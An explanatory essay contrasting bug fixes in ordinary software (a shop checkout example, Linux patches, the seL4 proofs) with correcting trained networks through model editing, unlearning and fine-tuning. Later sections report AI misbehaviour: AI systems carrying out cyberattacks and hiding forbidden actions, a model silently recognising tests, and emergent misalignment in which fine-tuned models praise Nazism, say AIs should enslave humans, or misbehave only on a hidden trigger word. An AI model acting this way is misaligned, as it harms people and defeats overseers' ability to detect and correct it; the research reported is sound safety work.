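```
def bigger(a, b):
    a_parts = [int(n) for n in a.split(".")]
    b_parts = [int(n) for n in b.split(".")]
    return a if a_parts > b_parts else b
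print(bigger("9.9", "9.11"))
```

The program splits 9.9 and 9.11 at the dot and compares the pieces in turn. The first pieces are both 9, and 11 is greater than 9, so the program prints 9.11. A beginner with a debugger would see the lists [9, 9] and [9, 11] and understand the problem within minutes. The method is correct for Bible verses and software version numbers, so perhaps the programmer copied it from a program for one of those.

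The comparison is a little unfair to Transluce, because most of the months of work went into building a tool that can be reused for other questions, and debuggers took years to develop too. Yudkowsky's other point is harder to answer. He noted that knowing roughly what millions of positions are associated with is different from knowing everything that one of them means. Someone reading the Python program can see that only the two lists affect the result. The Transluce researchers found an influence strong enough to matter, but they couldn't rule out others or say how the model compares numbers when it answers correctly.

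### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers often test an explanation by intervening on the supposed cause, as Transluce did. If suppressing it removes the failure, they take that as evidence that they found the right place. The main result of Hase and colleagues was surprising because it weakened this reasoning.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing and ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact in a model's weights. For instance, ROME might make a model complete "Paris is located in" with "Italy". They chose which layer to edit partly based on the average results of causal tracing. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helped predict where an edit to that fact would work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each one at nine layers.

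Tracing did not help identify which layer to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful when tracing indicated that the layer mattered more (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be outside the layers that editing methods normally change, but edits to those layers worked anyway.

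One reason for caution about these figures is that ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time, on average, at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held up with other editing methods, models and measures of success. The researchers also designed a task to match tracing closely, where the edit had to recover the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Success on this task was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

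In code, too, a repair can work even when it is made away from the fault. The shop could fix the gift card failure by adding a line at the end of the checkout that sets the fee to zero on orders of £50 or more. The charge would then be right, but the faulty line would still be there, so the repair's success would be poor evidence of where the fault was. The 2023 result likewise means that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, and that knowing where information is stored may not tell an editor where to make a change. It doesn't mean that facts have no location in a network.

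*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) looked for the best possible edit at each location and found a case where editing randomly chosen parts of a model could change its behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. A careful test of the Transluce explanation would therefore also suppress a similar number of unrelated activations to see whether that fixes the answer too.

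Others still see successful edits as a sign of locality. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) treats ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, as strong evidence that local changes can alter at least some kinds of knowledge. It adds that researchers have mostly studied simple facts because they are easiest to test, so other things a model learns may be organised differently.

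Later research has also changed the advice about where to edit. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), several recent studies got better results by editing attention or MLP layers deeper in the network than the early layers that ROME and MEMIT target. The paper also warns that many edits change the model's outputs without changing the underlying knowledge. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) first traces where facts have their effect, then, as a separate step, directly measures which layers and tokens are best to edit.

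Shone and Dunlap offer a likely reason why editing a fact works in so many places. They found that models recall a fact through several interpretable paths. An editor could then override the fact on a path that tracing had ranked low. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) similarly describes concepts as spread over many components, none of which holds the complete knowledge. If so, it may be a mistake to look for one place where a model keeps a fact, though a complete list of the contributing parts might exist.

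### From full explanations to practical diagnosis

A complete list would be long, and the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about producing one. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. Anthropic's team followed a year later.

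Some newer interpretability tools work without searching for parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

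Researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It helped them diagnose several worrying behaviours and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to diagnose a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. The tool's descriptions are less direct evidence than a debugger's display. They can suggest what the model was taking into account, but they don't identify the weights responsible.

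*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained Anthropic's change of direction on 3 December. For years the interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how those work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

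This became more urgent after Claude and other AI systems carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation influenced the decision. These questions are broader than which line of code is wrong, and an investigator can make progress on them without fully explaining the mechanism.

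Translating internal activity into text has proved easier. Lindsey also sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes.

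## Fixing a fault in code and checking the fix

The programmer has traced the £4 charge to the checkout code, which subtracts the gift card before it works out delivery. The repair moves one line. In this listing, "-" marks the line the programmer removed and "+" the line that replaces it:

```
  total = basket_total
+ fee = delivery_fee(total)
  if gift_card > 0:
      total = total - gift_card
- fee = delivery_fee(total)
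```

The £62 order now gets free delivery, and the customer still owes £47.

In October 2025 Boyd Kane published an essay about the assumptions people wrongly carry over from ordinary software to AI. Kane wrote that once developers have fixed a bug in ordinary software, it won't come back. A similar bug may appear later, but it will be a different one, so patient developers can reduce the number of bugs over time. Kane added in footnotes that developers need tests to guard against regressions, and that the essay's general statements about software don't hold for parallel code, distributed systems and complicated interactions between software and people.

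Kane is right that a corrected line stays corrected until someone edits it. But the correction may be wrong or incomplete, or may break something else. Developers can check for this by reading the change, by running regression tests or, much more rarely, by proof.

### Reading the change

A reviewer can check the shop's repair in about a minute. The delivery calculation now gets the full value of the order, the subtraction still happens, and no line between the old position and the new one uses the fee.

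Reviewing often leads to corrections. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) examined fixes for Linux kernel bugs reported by syzbot, an automated testing system. For 1,099 of these bugs, developers wrote more than one version of the fix. The most common reason for revision, at 27.4 per cent, was a problem with the message describing the change. Developers also revised 25.4 per cent of these fixes because of correctness problems, 16.7 per cent because of race conditions and 16.5 per cent because the fix was incomplete.

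The lines in a change may look right and still be wrong because of code elsewhere. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, give an example from Linux. A network device with illegal characters in its name could crash the kernel, so a developer added a check:

```
err = dev_get_valid_name(net, dev, name);
if (err)
```

In C, the condition on the second line is true for any number except 0, so the kernel would reject the name unless the function returned 0. But the function returns a negative number for a bad name and zero or more for a good one, so the repair rejected most valid names and gave attackers a new way to disrupt the machine. A later patch changed the condition to `err < 0`. A reviewer would have had to know what the function returns to spot the mistake.

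### Running the tests again

The shop's programmer can turn the customer's complaint into a regression test, which will fail if anyone ever moves the line back. Older tests check that the repair hasn't damaged anything else. Suppose a programmer in a hurry had simply deleted the subtraction:

| Test | Before the repair | Subtraction deleted | Line moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| £62 order with a £15 gift card: delivery is free | fails | passes | passes |
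| Same order: £47 left to pay | passes | fails | passes |
| £46 order without a gift card: delivery costs £4 | passes | passes | passes |

Deleting the subtraction makes delivery free but charges the customer the full £62. Only the second test reveals this, and only if somebody has written it. In a large system, running every test after each change can take too long, so teams often run only the tests that the change could affect. This is easier in a program with a low propagation cost.

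Linux developers rely on users as well as tests. The first rule for patches to stable kernels, the versions meant for everyday use, is that they must be "obviously correct and tested". Corbet (2020) notes in *Revisiting stable-kernel regressions* that people have complained about regressions in these versions for nearly as long as the versions have existed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* explains how developers report a regression, and the change that introduced it, to a program called regzbot, which then links later patches to the report. In December 2022 LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, called the kernel's testing infrastructure "still inadequate", though growing.

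### Proving that the rest stays the same

A proof can cover every possible input at once. It can also establish that a piece of code leaves other things alone, using the frame rule of separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and colleagues developed around 2000:

```
if     {P} C {Q}
then   {P * R} C {Q * R}
provided that C changes no variable that R mentions
```

- C is a command, which can be anything from one line to a whole program.
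- P is a statement about the program's variables and memory before C runs.
- Q is a statement about them after C has finished. The first line means that if P is true when C starts, C runs without a memory error, and Q is true if and when it finishes.
- R is a statement about something else, called the frame.
- The star means "and separately". Both statements are true, and they depend on separate parts of memory.

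If the gift card is always £15, the repaired checkout has two variables to follow, "total" and "fee". When the program reaches the subtraction, "total" is 62 and "fee" is already 0. Simple arithmetic gives:

```
{total = 62}  total = total - 15  {total = 47}
```

Here R can be the statement that the fee is 0. The command changes only "total", and R mentions only "fee", so the frame rule gives:

```
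{total = 62 * fee = 0}  total = total - 15  {total = 47 * fee = 0}
```

The gift card therefore can't bring back the delivery charge. R could also describe a million other variables, and nobody would have to check them one by one. But R couldn't be "total is at least 50", because the command changes "total". The subtraction makes that statement false.

The star matters in languages such as C, where two names can refer to the same place in memory. If the fee and the total shared a place, subtracting from one would change the other. The rule also requires that the code C use only memory that P describes or that C obtains while running. The label program that wrote a nine-byte postcode into eight bytes would break this requirement. An attempt to prove it correct would fail at the label code, even though the visible failure was in the delivery charge.

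This gives an exact meaning to the idea that a change doesn't affect the rest of the program. If a programmer rewrites C and proves that the new version still takes P to Q, every proof that relied only on that fact remains valid. A bug fix often has to change Q, because the old result was wrong, and people must recheck whatever relied on the old Q. A fix can still affect other code that uses its results. If the shop's invoices include the delivery fee, correcting the fee changes the invoices too.

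### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about a working operating system is for seL4, a microkernel, which does only the most basic jobs of an operating system and leaves the rest to separate programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification requires, and a computer checked every step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or let a program take it over with a buffer overflow.

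The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered about 7,500 of the C lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that others could reuse.

Student projects and work on another version of the kernel revealed 16 defects in the C code before the main work on its proof began. The proof revealed another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places where someone had forgotten to update the code, so ordinary use and testing can miss many simple mistakes.

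The kernel's parts depend heavily on one another, so Klein and colleagues could not treat most of it as an untouched frame. They proved more than 150 invariants, statements that must remain true as the kernel runs, such as that the links in a list point to the right items. For each one, they had to show that no part of the kernel could break it. The cost of proving the kernel correct again after a change therefore depended less on the number of lines than on how many of these statements the change affected:

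| Change to seL4 | Work to prove it correct again |
|---|---|
| Local optimisation with no visible effect | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New request combining several existing ones | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | About one person-year |

The reply permissions changed less than 5 per cent of the code but needed 17 per cent as much work as the original proof.

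The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, people have found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The foundation promotes seL4, and some of the unverified code, such as support for several processor cores, is harder to get right. Even so, the absence of known defects in about 10,000 lines over more than 15 years is strong evidence that the proof works.

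The proof still assumes that some parts of the system work correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, the assembly code, cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also assumes that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The compiler was on the list in 2009, but on some processors a separate tool now checks its output. The proof that the kernel stops programs from learning one another's secrets doesn't cover leaks through timing.

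In 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced a release that fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and in code the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported some of these problems.

The specification may also be wrong. If the shop's owner had written "more than £50" by mistake, a proof would show that the faulty ">" met the specification.

Heiser (2026), in an article also called *seL4*, writes that the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and that its proofs have grown to well over a million lines. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about 100 times the effort. Dividing it into ten equal modules could in theory reduce that to ten times the effort, but Heiser calls such estimates highly optimistic. AI may reduce the effort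 more, since AI systems can now prove most of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 proofs.

### How often fixes are faulty

Developers check fixes to almost all other software by reading and testing the code, and many of the fixes are faulty. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for post-release bugs in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a mature commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of these fixes were wrong and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which include race conditions, the figure was 39 per cent. Developers who had never worked on the files involved made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes.

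*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, quotes the software researcher Capers Jones as saying that roughly 7 per cent of repairs introduce a new defect, and that the share had exceeded 20 per cent in very complex and badly structured programs.

More recent figures for security flaws are much lower. Qi and colleagues collected 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software that developers had patched by May 2025. The first fix was incomplete in 641 cases (2.6 per cent) and introduced a new bug in 119 (0.5 per cent). These figures don't show that fixes have become much more reliable since 2011, because Qi and colleagues could count a faulty fix only if the public record of the vulnerability listed more than one patch. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that these records leave out later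 corrections, and cite an earlier study that found 12 per cent of security fixes incomplete.

The Linux developer Guenter Roeck gave an even lower estimate, putting the regression rate for stable kernels at about 0.15 per cent in a discussion quoted in *Stable trees and release time* (Gilbert, 2018). These figures must differ partly because of what people counted and how hard they looked for later problems. They vary too widely to give a single rate, but the higher ones show that faulty fixes can be common even in software with skilled developers.

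Liu and colleagues examined 26 faulty security fixes in Linux and found three common causes. Some developers treated the symptom of a crash without understanding its cause. Others fixed one part of the kernel and missed the same fault in a similar part. Others understood the fault but made a new mistake while correcting it. In one case, a developer cleared the wrong piece of memory, which had a very similar name to the right one. The kernel could leak data as a result, and nobody noticed the mistake for 1,564 days.

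Qi and colleagues found that in almost all cases where a first patch created a new vulnerability, the patch's author was already highly experienced, often a founder or core developer of the project. This is compatible with the 2011 result, because someone can know a project well and still be new to one of its files.

### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage on 11 November 2026 that disrupted email and other services worldwide. Microsoft later traced part of the problem to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. On 17 November Apple blamed an internal update for disruptions to some of its services, and an internal network at the National Security Agency went down.

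AI had recently helped find widespread security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install updates. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to patching, telling Fox News that some systems had "not come back up" as expected after it. The agency said only that the network had gone offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reported that banks also linked outages to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found.

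The Microsoft outage is the clearest example of a faulty fix, because the company identified a defect in the fix itself. The NSA case is less certain, since a system may fail to restart after an update for reasons unrelated to the new code. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

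Former security officials warned that pressure to patch quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). But organisations that take longer to test a patch remain exposed once it is public. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to study security patches and work out which flaws they repair.

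### Does a fixed bug stay fixed?

Kane's claim is easiest to defend for a single fault with a correct repair and a regression test that would catch its return. In practice, developers may mark a bug as fixed when it isn't. Microsoft researchers found enough of these bugs in Windows to study which ones people reopen (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened*, 2012).

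Repairs can also cause a series of new faults. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines cases where the fix for one regression introduced another. Kane could correctly reply that each of these is a different bug, but the new bugs still weaken the claim that patience reduces the total. The total may still fall if developers also get better at avoiding new bugs. In 2022 LWN suggested that better tools might be helping Linux developers find old bugs and prevent new ones, and that stricter review might have kept the number of new bugs roughly constant while the amount of new code grew. But it cautioned that developers had also become more careful about labelling fixes, which raises the number of recorded fixes even if the real number stays the same.

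In principle, developers can write an exact specification, prove that a repair meets it for every input, and show that the repair does not affect separate parts of the program. The developers of seL4 did much of this for a whole operating system kernel. Most teams instead read the change, run whatever tests they have and wait for users to report problems, usually because a proof would cost far more than the faults it would prevent.

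Besides the expense of proofs, many programs have no specification exact enough to prove anything against, and proofs are much harder when several activities run at the same time. Heiser notes that seL4's verification still applies only to a single processor core, and work on a multicore version was continuing in 2026.

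## Correcting a trained network and checking the correction

The shop's delivery network still charges £4 on orders between £50.00 and £51.79. No line of code causes this error, so the shop would have to train the network further on orders in that range. Boiten objects that fixes made by retraining are not localised and that regression testing is impossible, so developers are likely to introduce new errors without discovering them.

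### How a correction spreads

Suppose a network gives the output *f*(*x*) on an input *x*, when it should give *y*. With the loss ½(*f*(*x*) − *y*)², one step of gradient descent works like this:

1. The slopes of the loss are (*f*(*x*) − *y*) × ∇*f*(*x*). Here ∇*f*(*x*) is the list of slopes of the output, one for each weight.
2. Gradient descent changes the weights by −η × (*f*(*x*) − *y*) × ∇*f*(*x*).
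3. The network uses the same weights for every other input *x*′. To estimate how the output on *x*′ moves, multiply the change in each weight by the slope of *f*(*x*′) for that weight, and add up the results.

This gives the spillover from *x* to *x*′:

change in *f*(*x*′) ≈ −η × (*f*(*x*) − *y*) × ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

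Say the shop scores its emails so that staff can answer the most urgent ones first. The score is a weighted sum of three inputs, one for each of the words "delivery", "thanks" and "refund". Each input is 1 if the email contains its word and 0 if it doesn't, and each weight is 0.5. A thank-you note about a delivery, *x* = (1, 1, 0), scores 1 but should score 0. A request to refund a delivery charge, *x*′ = (1, 0, 1), also scores 1, as it should.

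In a weighted sum, the slopes are simply the inputs. The inner product of *x* with itself is 2, and the inner product of *x* and *x*′ is 1, because the two emails share one word. With a step size of 0.25, the score of the thank-you note changes by −0.25 × 1 × 2 = −0.5, and the score of the refund request by −0.25 × 1 × 1 = −0.25. The weights are now (0.25, 0.25, 0.5):

| Email contains | Score before | Score after |
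|---|---|---|
| "delivery" and "thanks" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "delivery" and "refund" | 1 | 0.75 |
| "refund" only | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The step moved the thank-you note's score halfway to its target, and it also moved a refund request down the queue. The formula is exact here because the score is a weighted sum. For a network with several layers, it is an approximation that holds for small steps.

Spillover is zero if the network made no error on *x*, since then there is nothing to correct. It is also zero if the inner product is zero. For example, the email that contains only "refund" shares no words with the thank-you note, so its score stays the same. In a larger network, positive and negative contributions can also cancel out.

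The slopes of the delivery neuron's sum are the order total and 1, so the inner product for orders of £42 and £30 is 42 × 30 + 1, or 1,261. The inner product is positive for any two orders, so training on one order moves the sum for all of them in the same direction. This doesn't always change the fee. When the shop fine-tuned the neuron on a single £42 order, the sum for a £30 order rose from −10.9 to about −9.6, still far too low for free delivery.

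A programmer can use the frame rule to prove that a change doesn't affect separate parts of memory. An ordinary network has no separate weights for separate inputs, although gradient routing can reserve some. Developers can still use the formula to estimate how a small training step will affect the network's output on other inputs, but they have to think of those inputs themselves, and the slopes change during training.

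### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers ran into this problem long before chatbots. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up their experience with commercial systems as "changing anything changes everything". If one input's values start to follow a different pattern, retraining may alter the weights on all the other inputs. Adding an input, training on different examples or adjusting a training setting can have the same effect.

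Sculley and colleagues also warned about leaving a model unchanged and training a small second model to correct its output. This is a quick way for a team to get a slightly different model, but the second model learns to compensate for the particular mistakes of the first. If someone later improves the first model, the two together may do worse, much like the climate model whose cloud and ice errors cancelled out.

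"Everything" is an exaggeration, as the third email shows. But it is a sensible assumption for a team that hasn't measured the spillover.

### Can developers run regression tests on a network?

Developers can store a set of prompts with acceptable answers and run them again after every change, as programmers do with their tests, so Boiten's statement that regression testing is impossible is too strong if taken literally. Boiten's reasons are more convincing than that conclusion. Many models choose their words partly at random, so one correct answer shows that a model can answer correctly but not that it always will. Also, nobody has a meaningful measure of how much of a network a set of tests covers.

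Randomness is the easier problem, because developers can run each test many times. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent attempts, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, that limit is one in 1,000, so a service that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily. The calculation applies only to requests that resemble the tests.

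Choosing the tests is harder. Testing the delivery program with an £80 order gives good evidence about a £90 order, because a reader can see that the code treats the two alike. A programmer can also often work out which tests a change could affect. With a language model, two prompts that look equivalent to a person may get different answers, and retraining may change any of those answers. Regression tests therefore work on networks, but each passing test gives much less evidence about untested inputs than it would for a program.

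### Editing a single fact

Model editing tries to keep spillover small by design. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT calculate a change to a few tables of weights directly, without a long series of training steps. (Tracing where a model holds a fact turned out to be a poor guide to where to edit it.)

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) sets out three measures that researchers usually apply to an edit. If the edit is that Paris is in Italy, they look like this:

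| Measure | Question | Test after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Does the model give the new answer? | "Paris is located in" → Italy |
| Generalisation | Does it do so in other wordings and related contexts? | "Which country would I visit to see Paris?" → Italy |
| Locality | Does unrelated knowledge stay the same? | "Lyon is located in" → France |

Editing a fact should change a network's answers to rewordings of that fact and also to questions about its consequences. If Paris is in Italy, for example, a tourist there should probably learn some Italian. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences, which they called ripple effects, with a set of 5,000 edits. Editing methods often failed to change the answers that depended on the new fact. Simply stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

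Ripple effects also make locality harder to define. After the edit, it is unclear whether the model should still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. A programmer who changed a fact in a database would face the same question, but only for the code that uses that fact, whereas a language model may use the fact in any conversation.

The measured success rate of edits also depends on how researchers score answers. Many studies tested an edited model by feeding it the correct answer word by word and checking that it predicted each next word, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues had the models write their own answers to ordinary questions. The success rate for single edits was 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. *EtCon* (2025) follows their design and adds questions that take several steps of reasoning.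 A stronger model judges the complete answer, including anything irrelevant the edited model goes on to write.

### A thousand edits

A shop that corrects its program every week for 20 years makes about 1,000 changes. A method for editing trained networks should also be able to handle 1,000 corrections, but this is much harder than making one. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* explains that small unwanted changes add up and that later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones.

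AlphaEdit, published by Junfeng Fang and colleagues in 2025, tackles the accumulation directly. It allows only changes to the weights that have no effect on a set of inputs the researchers want to protect. The email scores show the idea. To protect the refund request (1, 0, 1), the shop removes from the correction (1, 1, 0) the part that points in the same direction:

(1, 1, 0) − ½ × (1, 0, 1) = (0.5, 1, −0.5)

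The inner product of the result with (1, 0, 1) is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A step of 0.25 in this direction gives weights of (0.375, 0.25, 0.625). The thank-you note now scores 0.625, and the refund request still scores exactly 1.

Protecting one email has two drawbacks. The thank-you note has moved less than it did with the ordinary step, and the email that contains only "refund", which the shop forgot to list, has risen from 0.5 to 0.625. The ordinary step left that email unchanged.

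A real model has too much knowledge to list, so AlphaEdit estimates what to protect from a finite sample. As *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes, this makes the protection only approximate. Each edit slightly changes knowledge it was meant to protect, and these changes build up over a long series of edits. Several methods published in 2026 try to update the protected set during the series.

Standard tests of edits can miss serious damage to a model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and editing method. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell to the level of guessing, even though edit success was still 100 per cent and the usual locality test showed no damage.

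Anand's gentlest method left the exam score unchanged to four decimal places, but it did damage that few teams would have thought to write a regression test for. Anand gave the model questions along with passages that contradicted what it had learned, and measured how strongly it favoured its own answer over the passage's. This preference varied a great deal from fact to fact before the edits, but afterwards its variation across unedited facts was 36 per cent smaller. In the quarter of cases where the model was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent.

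*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It introduces new facts through stories and trains the model to reason with them. Over five successive batches, earlier edits faded only modestly, and the MMLU score did not fall. However, five updates are a milder test than 1,000, and this method does not make a small, calculated change to the weights.

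### Knowledge that comes back

Some corrections remove information, such as a private address or instructions for making a weapon. Deleting a line of code removes it from the program. Researchers call the equivalent for networks "unlearning", and the usual methods train a finished model to stop giving the unwanted answers.

In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used editing methods, including ROME, to delete facts from GPT-J, and then tried to extract them. They succeeded up to 38 per cent of the time, partly by reading the model's intermediate activations, where traces of the old answer remained.

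Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They made a model unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned it on some of them and asked about the others. If the information had left the weights, relearning some facts should not help with unrelated ones. But the model regained 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the facts it had not seen again, which showed that the unlearning had mostly taught it not to answer.

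Knowledge can even return when nobody is trying to recover it. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten, but 83 per cent after rounding to four bits. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to avoid harming other abilities, and rounding can erase changes that small.

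A regression test run before the rounding would have passed. In software, this would be like a bug returning when someone compressed the program, which lossless compression never causes.

However, Bruce Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that unlearning lasts much better if developers then train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The new network copies the old one's behavior without inheriting knowledge that unlearning had suppressed but not removed. This takes a large share of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

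### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behaviour on seemingly unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. It also praised Nazi ideology, wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills.

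On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers wanted, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, about half of the answers were misaligned. The figures depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate in the original work was 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions.

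Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when they trained models on secure code. It mostly disappeared when the training examples kept the same insecure answers but showed users asking for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. So the spillover did not depend only on the text the model learned to produce.

Checking only the code these models wrote would not have revealed the problem, and neither would some broader checks. Some models gave acceptable answers to the eight questions in ordinary prose but misaligned ones when they had to format their answers as Python code. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only if the user's message contained a particular word. A tester who didn't know the word could run any number of prompts without finding anything wrong.

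### One direction in the activations

If training on insecure code makes a model recommend crimes, the two behaviours probably share something inside the network. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) identified a large part of what they share. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers in subjects such as car maintenance. One feature became much more active after the fine-tuning. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, including war criminals and fictional villains.

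A feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add or subtract. Adding this feature's direction in the original model produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it in the fine-tuned models almost eliminated such answers in the model trained on insecure code, but reduced them less in a model trained on bad legal advice.

OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who hands over dangerous code without mentioning the danger might well give other bad advice. A model trained on text about such people can fit the examples by making that character more prominent, which affects its answers on every subject the character might talk about.

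The same breadth can help with repairs. When OpenAI fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code, 120 examples were enough to reduce the rate of misaligned answers to zero.

Others have since found similar structure in different models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, changed single features in four open models. These changes could make up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned, or return misaligned models close to normal. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in overlapping ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites evidence that separately fine-tuned models have similar misalignment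 directions.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some other features, and that strengthening several of these can realign a model.

Nadaf measured the spillover in a model with 14 billion weights. For 75 groups of prompts unrelated to coding, he calculated how much the first training step would favour a misaligned answer over an aligned one. This quantity is almost the inner product in the formula above. In 69 per cent of the groups, a step on insecure code favoured the misaligned answer more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material did. The difference was small, about 7 per cent of the total effect.

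The measurement also showed that spillover is hard to interpret. A first training step on harmless conversations pushed slightly more in the misaligned direction than a first step on insecure code. The first-step result for each group of prompts predicted fairly well how far that group would move over the next 375 steps, but mainly because some prompts are easier to move than others, whatever the training.

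Nadaf then tried to fix the misalignment. Before fine-tuning, he gave the model the same text, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded which directions in the activations differed. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing the recorded directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. His three attempts to edit the misalignment out of the weights after training all failed. After the most precise edit, the misalignment came back when he pushed the activations as hard as he had before it.

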